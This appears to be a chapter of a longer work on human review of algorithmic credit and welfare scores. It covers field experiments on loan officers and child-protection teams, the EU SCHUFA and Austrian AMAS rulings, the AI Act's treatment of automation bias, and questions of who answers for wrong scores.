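In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang whose AI model decided every small-business loan without loan officers from 2021 to mid-2023. After that, regulators capped the lender's interest rates at 24 per cent, so it could no longer compensate for high risks by charging more, and growing competition pushed it to lend to a wider range of small firms. The lender then hired experienced loan officers to make the final decisions.

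The model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigns an officer, who questions the applicant online for about 30 minutes and has to write down the reasons for the decision. For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit with their estimate of what the model's terms would have earned. On average, the officers increased profit, mostly by changing the size of the loan.

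Their contribution varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of the amount lent. The table shows how it changed with circumstances, and the last column converts the figures into money for an invented loan of 300,000 yuan.

| Circumstance | Change, as a share of the standard deviation | On a 300,000-yuan loan |
|---|---|---|
| The officer recorded soft information, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit | +3.5 to +7.5% | +630 to +1,350 yuan |
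| The officer had a conflict of interest or weak control over colleagues, for example a shared hometown with the borrower or pressure to approve more loans | −9.7 to −16.2% | −1,750 to −2,900 yuan |
| The officer distrusted the algorithm or was tired | −3.8 to −23.8% | −680 to −4,300 yuan |

These are correlations, and some of the indicators are indirect. For example, Chen and colleagues treat loans to borrowers with debts elsewhere as a sign of distrust in the algorithm, but officers might do worse on those loans because the loans are complicated. The calculation also covers only approved loans, so it leaves out both the good applicants whom officers refused against the model's recommendation and the bad loans they stopped.

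Even so, these results fit well with those for trade credit. In both settings, people improved decisions when they had information the model lacked, and made them worse by the lender's standards when they had other reasons to be generous.

That advantage may not last. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of his research, Tian Lu describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 applications for small loans. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model to write their applications. When 15 to 30 per cent had done so, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without any increase in defaults. At 60 to 75 per cent, the applications sounded so similar that evaluators learned less from them, put in less effort and made worse decisions. The study is still under review, but it suggests that soft information from written applications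 may become less useful, so that officers have to rely more on conversations.

### A score that staff used without obeying

The strongest field evidence from a public agency comes from a Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for a randomly chosen share of the families reported to them. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

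The researchers measured harm with hospital records that neither the tool nor the workers had. Among children whose teams had access to the score, injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Taken alone, this result is suggestive (p = 0.068), and an earlier abstract by Grimon and Mills put the fall at 29 per cent. The evidence is somewhat firmer for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is roughly a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

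Workers achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were being harmed and away from those in better health, not by following the score. They investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. A child with a long history could therefore get a high score even if the new report described nothing that counted as abuse. A clear report of sexual abuse required an investigation even if the family had no history. The teams' notes suggest that the summary saved them effort on the history and helped them concentrate on what had changed.

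Grimon and Mills compared teams that had the score with teams that did not. For legal and practical reasons, they could not let the score decide alone, so they relied on simulations to conclude that people with the score would do better than the score by itself. Their finding that access to the score reduced unequal treatment of Black children is also tentative, because the trial included only 170 Black children. The trial does show that staff can benefit from a score while rejecting much of what it implies.

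Access to a prediction does not always help professionals. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the patient did.

### Showing the algorithm's reasons

Even a well-informed operator has to know when to use her information. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied this in a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators first made their own decision on an application, then saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The researchers varied two things, which produced four conditions:

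| | Algorithm's reasons hidden | Algorithm's reasons shown |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information about the applicant | recommendation only | recommendation with its main reasons |
| Rich information about the applicant | recommendation only | recommendation with its main reasons |

The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, both in approving good applicants and in refusing bad ones. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* reports that showing the reasons reduced this improvement when evaluators had limited information and increased it when they had rich information.

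Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. Evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they chose better when to disagree.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when its reasons did not fit together, and these disagreements were more likely to be right. The researchers call this self-contradiction. For instance, the algorithm might recommend a refusal but list punctual repayments and low debts among its main reasons. By contrast, general differences in how evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants led to more disagreement without better decisions. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as expected from the arithmetic when an algorithm is accurate.

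Lu told ASU News that evaluators also wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. That is impressive for a profit-seeking lender, given how often an override that approves someone has to be right to make money. The researchers varied what evaluators could see. They did not test an instruction to be sceptical, although the article presents the experiment as evidence for encouraging officers to question AI.

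A second experiment supports the finding that explanations and information work best together. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with a large Asian microloan company that varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine, and whether it explained its decisions. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate below the machine's. Having both also shrank the gap between men and women. Lu and Zhang suggest that it led evaluators to rethink the case, for example by connecting a new fact with one that they and the machine had overlooked.

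This makes sense, because an evaluator with few facts has nothing to compare the explanation with. The explanation may simply sound convincing, or it may draw her attention to a detail the algorithm has already taken into account.

Staff may choose not to see the explanation for a score. In an experiment described in *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI when its explanation revealed that it had marked down women or non-White borrowers. But if their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial. Staff may therefore skip explanations if a bank makes them optional and ties pay to repayment.

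### Other ways to design a review

In Green and Chen's laboratory experiments, people who judged each case before seeing the score made the most accurate estimates. The field evidence is weaker. Every evaluator in *The Power of Disagreement* judged first, so the experiment did not test whether the order mattered. The Colorado teams also heard the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, and there was no comparison group that saw the score first. Judging first takes time on every file, including the many where the score is right, so a bank might reserve it for borderline cases.

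There is less evidence for telling staff how uncertain a score is, and none of the lending experiments tested it. Beside each score, the Colorado tool displayed the child's probability of entering foster care, which was 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. So even among children with the highest score, more than half would not enter foster care. Yet the teams appear to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20. The probability measures the child's risk rather than the uncertainty of the estimate, but if staff ignore it, they may well ignore a measure of uncertainty too.

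An institution can also plant known errors to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. A bank could take a closed file, record a severance payment as zero income and see whether the analyst notices. If analysts catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

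The test needs unaltered files too, because an analyst who rejects every score will catch every planted error. If the score is normally wrong in 10 per cent of cases and analysts catch 60 per cent of its mistakes, they must override fewer than 7 per cent of the correct scores to reduce errors overall. The bank must also intercept the planted files before they affect a real applicant. A bank can easily plant a factual error of this kind, but it would struggle to plant a bad forecast because it does not know who will repay. The trials of lenders and child-protection workers did not test this method, although the software fault on the Allegheny County hotline accidentally created similar conditions.

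Auditing overrides by their outcomes has more support. Lu advises banks to regularly review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and, separately, wrongful refusals. Such a review would have exposed the difference between the two kinds of override in the example of 100. Because of selective labels, though, the bank will learn whether an officer was right to approve someone against the score, but not whether she was right to refuse someone. If the bank audits only known outcomes, it will therefore penalize officers for being too generous but never for being too strict, unless it lends to a random sample of the people they refused.

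On 1 July 2024, the lender in Zhejiang began to judge its officers on the quality of the loans they had approved, such as the default rate over the previous 12 months, as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that soft information then added more to profits and conflicts of interest did less damage, but distrust of the algorithm and fatigue did more damage. Officers who are held responsible for defaults may take more care over the cases they know well, but also meddle more or tire more quickly on other cases.

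The Swedish study suggests another kind of audit. An agency that distributes cases among staff at random can compare their results without deciding whether each override was right. It might then give more freedom to caseworkers who consistently beat the algorithm. It would first need to confirm their record on new cases, because some of the 20 per cent may only have been lucky.

Lu's summary also describes two unpublished trials of ways to change how staff see their role. In one, a microlender presented its evaluators as the main authority in the process. They thought about cases more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions were no worse. In the other, evaluators who had to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances made more accurate decisions. In a third trial, in the purchasing department of a Chinese company, either buyers or only their managers saw the AI's recommendations.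 When buyers saw the recommendations, they put in less effort and costs rose, but when only their managers did, buyers worked harder. A bank could try giving the score only to the person who checks the officer's decision.

### Ben Green's objection

These designs all assume that a human reviewer is a good safeguard if the institution supports her properly. Ben Green, who ran the loan-risk experiments with Chen, disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency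 and the supplier can blame that person.

Green and Chen warn that scores can shift policy. In their experiment with 2,140 members of the public, showing participants a risk score reduced the government aid they awarded by 8.3 per cent in a simulation. An audit of overrides would not reveal such a shift, even if staff caught every wrong score.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify using one for the decision and give evidence that any proposed human review will work. Second, the public must be able to examine that justification, and the agency may go ahead only after democratic approval. This moves the burden from the caseworker, who has a few minutes for each file, to the people who chose the tool.

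The child-protection trial is a good answer to Green's claim about ability, because ordinary staff used a score well and did not defer to it, even under time pressure and with lives at stake. Approving an algorithm in advance also cannot replace having a person review each case. A legislature could study the Arkansas algorithm's average accuracy for months without learning that it had ignored one client's diabetes. An agency that drops human review because it is imperfect may end up making the score binding.

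But Green does not propose to abolish human review, and the best evidence for it comes from institutions that did roughly what he asks. The Colorado county trained its teams and allowed a randomised trial. Polish job centres gave counsellors the power to override without checking whether they could use it in a five-minute interview. The evidence from Sweden suggests that an agency should check this even when its caseworkers have a proper meeting with each person.

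The disagreement is mostly about what an agency must show before it may count a human reviewer as a safeguard. A reasonable minimum would be a trial in which its own staff, with their usual workload, correct more mistakes than they create, weighted by the harm each mistake does. Australia's bill to restore overrides in home care would satisfy Green's demand for democratic approval, but nobody appears to have run such a trial with the assessors who would make the overrides.

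## When the law treats a score as the decision

In many countries, the law protects people more strongly when a machine makes a decision about them than when a person does. This gives institutions a legal reason to have someone review their scores, even if the reviewer never changes one.

In the earlier example, three employees each confirmed a refusal. Greta had checked the applicant's documents, Heike felt unable to disagree with the software, and Ilse couldn't see the documents. If the law requires only that a person confirm a refusal, all three refusals are human decisions. If the test is what determined the outcome, a court has to find out how each employee worked. European law has moved towards the second approach, but courts still disagree about how much evidence it requires.

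### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan can affect someone just as seriously, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

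There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if:

1. the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests;
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

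Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2020, an Austrian court took this to mean decisions made without any human intervention. On that reading, an employer could avoid the rule by having someone click a button to approve each decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court referred the question to the Court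 of Justice of the EU.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the judges held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. They checked the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The judges gave this word a broad meaning, which includes the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score from personal data without human involvement, so this condition was met.
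3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low, and the judges considered this significant enough.

The bank employee matters only at the third step. Because the judges treated the score as the decision, they asked only how strongly the bank relied on the score. They did not have to ask whether the employee's involvement meant that the loan refusal was not "solely" automated.

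Their main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score. The applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank usually could not give one because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an agency can break it even if no applicant objects. A score that counts as a decision is therefore illegal unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scores, and it doubted the provision's validity because the provision regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The CJEU left the question of validity to the German court.

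One objection is that an agency's legal duties now depend on what its customers do. A person's score could count as a decision at a bank that always follows it, but the same score would be only information at a bank that doesn't. An agency cannot watch every loan officer, but it sells scores for use in these decisions and can ask its customers how they use them, while an applicant has no practical way to find out.

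### How strongly is "strongly"?

According to the ruling, a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively", and another passage of the English text refers to a "determining role". The judges gave no percentage for how heavily the lender must rely on the score.

In an invented example, 200 applicants score below a lender's cut-off. The table shows how the ruling would probably apply if the lender refused different shares of them.

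| Low-scoring applicants refused | Share | Is the score an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 60% | Unclear without knowing why the lender approved the other 80 |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | Probably, because this matches "almost all cases" |
| 200 of 200 | 100% | Almost certainly |

A lender that refuses 120 of 200 applicants, or 60 per cent, might have an analyst who reads every file and refuses those 120 because of their income and debts. The score may then have played only a small part. But the lender might instead refuse all 120 applications for small loans automatically and send only the 80 larger ones to the analyst, who approves them. Article 22 protects each person separately, so the 80 approvals should not help the lender against someone whose small loan it refused on the score alone.

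Even a refusal rate of 95 per cent does not prove that the score was decisive. People with low scores often have other financial problems, and an analyst who had never seen the scores might have refused 180 of those 190 people. The score would then have changed the outcome for only ten. The lender could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of files. The ruling does not mention such a test. But when a lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score and claims to decide independently, it would be reasonable to expect this kind of evidence from it, since only the lender has the files.

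The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what happens to people with low scores, so the relevant figure is the percentage of those people who are refused, not the percentage of refusals that go to them. Suppose 1,000 applicants have low scores, and a lender refuses 380 of them and 20 other applicants. It could truthfully report that 95 per cent of its refusals went to people with low scores, although it refused only 38 per cent of the people with low scores.

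If front-desk staff must refuse a loan whenever the bank's internal model shows a red light, the bank's refusal is itself based solely on automated processing, whatever the credit agency's legal position. The bank then needs one of the three exceptions to the ban on such decisions. The agency's score may be harder to classify as a decision in this case, because the bank's model combines it with other facts, and a high income might outweigh a poor score.

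### Austria's jobseeker algorithm

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a private agency and a bank, but two weeks later an Austrian court applied it to a public employment service whose own advisers used its scores. The service had developed a model, AMAS, to estimate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The model used ten kinds of information, including age group, sex, nationality group, education, health, and care responsibilities, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. It used no information about motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

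Advisers were supposed to discuss the algorithm's result with the jobseeker and then make their own assessment, which affected what help the person could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not expensive specialised training.

The legal dispute over AMAS lasted five years.

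| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned AMAS from January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned the 2020 judgment and sent the case back |
| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again |

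In 2020, the Federal Administrative Court had relied on the advisers' final say. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), held that this did not settle the matter, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say on the loan. It accepted that training and instructions might stop advisers from following AMAS without question. Assignment to a group would then not depend solely on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

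The lower court had not established what else advisers would consider or how much weight they would give it. This mattered because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that the employment service's governing statute did not authorise automated decisions under Article 22. If AMAS was decisive, it was illegal unless another legal basis existed.

When the case came back, the Federal Administrative Court decided that AMAS was not decisive. PPC Land lists the safeguards it relied on:

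- Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their chances.
- They were authorised, and sometimes obliged, to depart from the computed value.
- The software could not overwrite their corrections.
- They could see a detailed explanation of a classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it.
- Managers could see how often advisers changed results and step in if they routinely accepted them.

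The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court replied that it saw no signs that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the clear guidelines and controls.

The Austrian controls were also meant to catch advisers who never disagreed with the score, whereas the Polish system drew attention only to overrides. But the court's conclusion was partly a prediction, because the employment service had planned to make AMAS mandatory in January 2021 and never did. Polish counsellors also had the authority to change profiles but rarely did. The Austrian pilot began in late 2018, and figures on what its advisers did when an interview contradicted the score would be stronger evidence than their instructions.

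The September 2025 judgment is the latest in the case. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, notes in *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound says the judgment supports the continued use of AMAS, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the employment service had to delete all the data and that the project is over. The judgment will therefore matter mainly to agencies that want to introduce a similar tool.

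### What an applicant can find out

A second case from Austria concerned what an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

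For the tenant from the first example, such an explanation might be that an existing mortgage would have moved her SCHUFA score from "acceptable" to "good". She would still not know where the bank sets its cut-off or how it weighs her income, so she would need a separate explanation from the bank if it had made its own automated decision.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that objects must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation in that particular case. A national law may not give trade secrets automatic priority.

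Austrian courts have since limited who can use this right. In 2019, a mail-order company requested a man's credit score from an agency. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. In April 2021, the man asked the agency what data it held about him. The data protection authority found that the agency should have explained the logic behind the score, and the Federal Administrative Court agreed, because scores like his were decisive for the companies that used them.

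The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned that judgment in June 2026. It held that a person can demand this explanation only if a specific automated decision about them had a legal or similarly significant effect. The possibility of such a decision is not enough, and the lower court had not established what the mail-order company had decided about this man.

This requirement fits the wording of Article 22, but it can be circular for an applicant. To get the explanation, he has to show that he was refused the contract because of the score, and he may need the explanation to find that out. In this case the judges would have to reconstruct what a mail-order company had done seven years earlier. The man would not have to prove how the score worked, but the company has the evidence of how it used the score.

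An applicant can reduce this difficulty by complaining about both companies at once. In August 2024, a person represented by the privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority can then ask the agency how it produced the score and the supplier how it used the score.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). That would make it easier for a bank to defend automated refusals, though applicants could still ask for human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal becomes law.

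### The AI Act and automation bias

While Article 22 of the GDPR restricts certain decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates how suppliers build AI systems and how organisations use them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits generally count as high-risk. Under Article 14 of the Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, among other things, "remain aware" of automation bias.

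These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on when a person must be involved in these decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act's drafting history does not explain why. They see a mismatch in Article 14, which requires the supplier to make awareness of the bias possible even though the supplier does not control all its causes. These include workload, training and how an organisation holds its staff accountable. For example, a supplier could put a warning on Heike's screen but could not lower her daily target, which only her bank can do.

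Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to train and support its overseers. The article does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making overseers aware of it. They also worry that suppliers will treat their own duty as a simple notice requirement. The flight simulations give some support to this worry, since on-screen reminders to verify did not help.

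Enforcement is the centre of their criticism. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably have to infer its absence from biased decisions. Several things make this difficult:

- One decision rarely proves bias.
- Repeating the decision process as an experiment would cost a lot of time and money.
- The regulator may not know what the right decision would have been.

The last problem is especially hard in lending because of selective labels. Fairness complicates it further. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose supplier considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer could still judge the selection fair, and she would have to follow EU discrimination law rather than the supplier's figure.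 It is then unclear which answer an unbiased overseer should have given.

For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the oversight was organised. An expert might ask what staff were told about automation bias, or check time stamps to see whether staff spent only a few seconds on each file.

Proof is hardest for a single applicant. A regulator inspecting a bank can examine thousands of decisions, and could require the bank to plant known errors in some files or hide the score in others. These tests could show that the bank's oversight does not work, though not what an employee was thinking when she refused one applicant. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a regulator may not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

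Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that naming only automation bias could push suppliers to make staff too sceptical of correct output. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion. They think the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that legislators would require something so expensive.

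They are also concerned about an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only support a human assessment. Suppliers judge for themselves whether it applies, and automation bias can lead staff to treat a supporting score as the decision. The exception doesn't cover most scores that predict default or unemployment, because they profile people, and the Act always treats a listed system that does so as high-risk.

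The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap because it excludes systems that only apply rules written by people. Such systems are still common in German lending. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the Act covers SCHUFA's system, although SCHUFA now uses some machine learning. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to a simple points table as much as to a neural network.

The two laws also use different tests. A bank could comply with the AI Act by training its staff, warning them about automation bias and giving them full authority to reject a score. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if staff still followed the score in almost every case, it could remain an automated decision under Article 22.

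### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American credit law largely doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer, whether through a loan officer's judgement or a fully automated system, must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender generally has to send this notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

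Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to name the factors that mattered most, such as late payments or too many recent loans. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any score it used.

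An American applicant therefore gets some explanation without having to prove that the score was decisive, which the Austrian mail-order customer has to do. But the explanation may not tell her much. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a notice that lists "too many recent loans" need not say how many fewer she would have needed for approval. These laws also give her no general right to have a person reconsider the application.

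The federal government has meanwhile been retreating from another part of fair-lending law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. This matters particularly for scores because a model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changing Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place, but an applicant cannot tell from the reasons in her own refusal letter whether a model refuses people like her more often.

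### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

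The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ilse's confirmation would probably not count as meaningful, while Greta's would. Heike's case is harder because she was formally free to disagree but had little freedom to do so in practice. Anyone applying the test has to consider the extent to which profiling was used to reach the decision, and the government can make further rules about what counts as meaningful.

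This test focuses on who makes the decision rather than on the influence of the score, which was the focus of the SCHUFA ruling. British courts may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it. A British credit agency therefore has a stronger argument that its customer, not the agency, made the decision.

Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to its Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the act to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes, so an organisation cannot avoid it just by having an employee confirm the result. But a privacy policy that describes kinds of decisions does not tell an applicant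 why she was refused or entitle her to a human review.

Two Australian bills from 2026 would change the role of automated decisions in opposite ways. The aged care bill would let assessors override the home-care algorithm, while a disability insurance bill would let computers make evaluative judgements. Checking a person's age against a fixed limit requires no such judgement, but deciding whether a kind of support is reasonable for someone involves weighing circumstances the rules may not have anticipated. If a law assigns that judgement to the computer, the score is the decision, and a court no longer needs to ask how much an official deferred to it.

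## Who answers for a wrong score and how it is put right

When the law lets a computer make a decision, no official has judged the case, and a person harmed by a mistake may not know whom to turn to. Having an operator sign the decision does not solve this problem if she did not make the mistake and cannot correct it.

### Cause, blame, explanation and correction

Suppose a phone company reports another customer's unpaid bill to a credit agency under the tenant's name. Her score falls, and the bank's traffic light turns red. The phone company caused the error, but she will probably blame the front-desk employee who tells her she was refused. The bank may have to explain the refusal, although it knows nothing about the mix-up. Only the phone company and the credit agency can correct the entry.

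Being responsible for an error can mean causing it, deserving blame for it, having to explain it or being able to correct it. A different person or organisation may be responsible in each sense. A clerk can cause an error without deserving blame, for example through a typing slip that any careful person might make. The credit agency has to correct the mistyped entry even if it did nothing wrong. The law can also make an employer pay for an employee's mistake without finding the employer at fault.

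### Is the operator who signs responsible?

An institution that blames the operator relies on an argument like this:

1. An operator is responsible for a wrong decision she signs if she could have known it was wrong, could have changed it, had the time to do so, and would not have been penalised for it.
2. She could have known, because she had the file and had often met the person.
3. She could have changed the decision.
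4. She had enough time.
5. Her employer would not have penalised her.
6. She is therefore responsible.

The conclusion is true if the premises are. The table tests premises 2 to 5 on Poland's jobseeker profiles, which were advisory, and Australia's home-care levels, which are binding.

| Premise | Polish counsellor | Australian assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Could know | Partly: she met the person, but the formula was secret at first | Often: she has assessed the person, though she may not know how the algorithm weighs the answers |
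| Could change the decision | Yes | No, only the answers behind it |
| Had the time | Rarely, in an average interview of about five minutes | Perhaps, but time does not help her |
| Would not be penalised | Doubtful: the system recorded every change, and staff feared trouble | No: the department planned to raise improper overrides with her employer |

The argument fails for the assessor because she cannot change the level. She is still responsible for recording accurate answers and for reporting a result she believes is wrong. The counsellor could change a profile, but the other three premises are weak in her case, so she deserves less blame than the argument suggests.

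The premise about penalties is the easiest to dispute, because the threat of a penalty reduces blame but does not always remove it. Fear of a reprimand is a poor excuse for a caseworker who knows that a family will lose its home if she says nothing, but a better one if she only suspects that a payment is ten euros too low. An operator who had no time to check a file may also deserve some blame if she signed a statement that she had checked it.

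Reporting a fault does not help if nobody acts on the report. The Canberra Times describes the evidence of Ms Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland who saw the flaws of Australia's Robodebt scheme first-hand and whose concerns were ignored. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how other public servants told the commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

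### Many hands, learning machines and crumple zones

If the operator is not responsible, it can be hard to say who is. In a 1996 article on accountability and computers, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described one reason, the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a computer system that no single contribution seems large enough to make anyone answerable for the harm. To keep people answerable, she proposed clearer standards of care for those who produce software, and strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm even without proof of negligence.

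Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with people blamed for things they could not control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish calls a human operator a "moral crumple zone" when the operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Heike had no time to check the documents, and her manager questioned every override, so she would be in this position if her bank blamed her for a refusal.

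Managers and suppliers can't escape responsibility merely because they could not predict a particular error. A haulage company that sends out lorries with untested brakes can foresee that someone may be hurt, even if it cannot say who. In the same way, a bank can estimate how often its model will wrongly refuse good applicants without knowing which ones, and it can give applicants a way to challenge a refusal. This answers Matthias in most cases of credit scoring, where the lender can test the model before using it.

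The reply is weaker if careful testing could not have revealed the fault. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the law can still require the institution to correct the decision and pay compensation. Elish's point also still holds, because the operator can end up taking the blame even when managers are answerable in principle.

The three best-known scandals over automated decisions in social support did not automate the same steps.

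| Step | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting people to check | Software compared income records | A learned risk model selected some, staff selected others | Software compared claims with employers' records |
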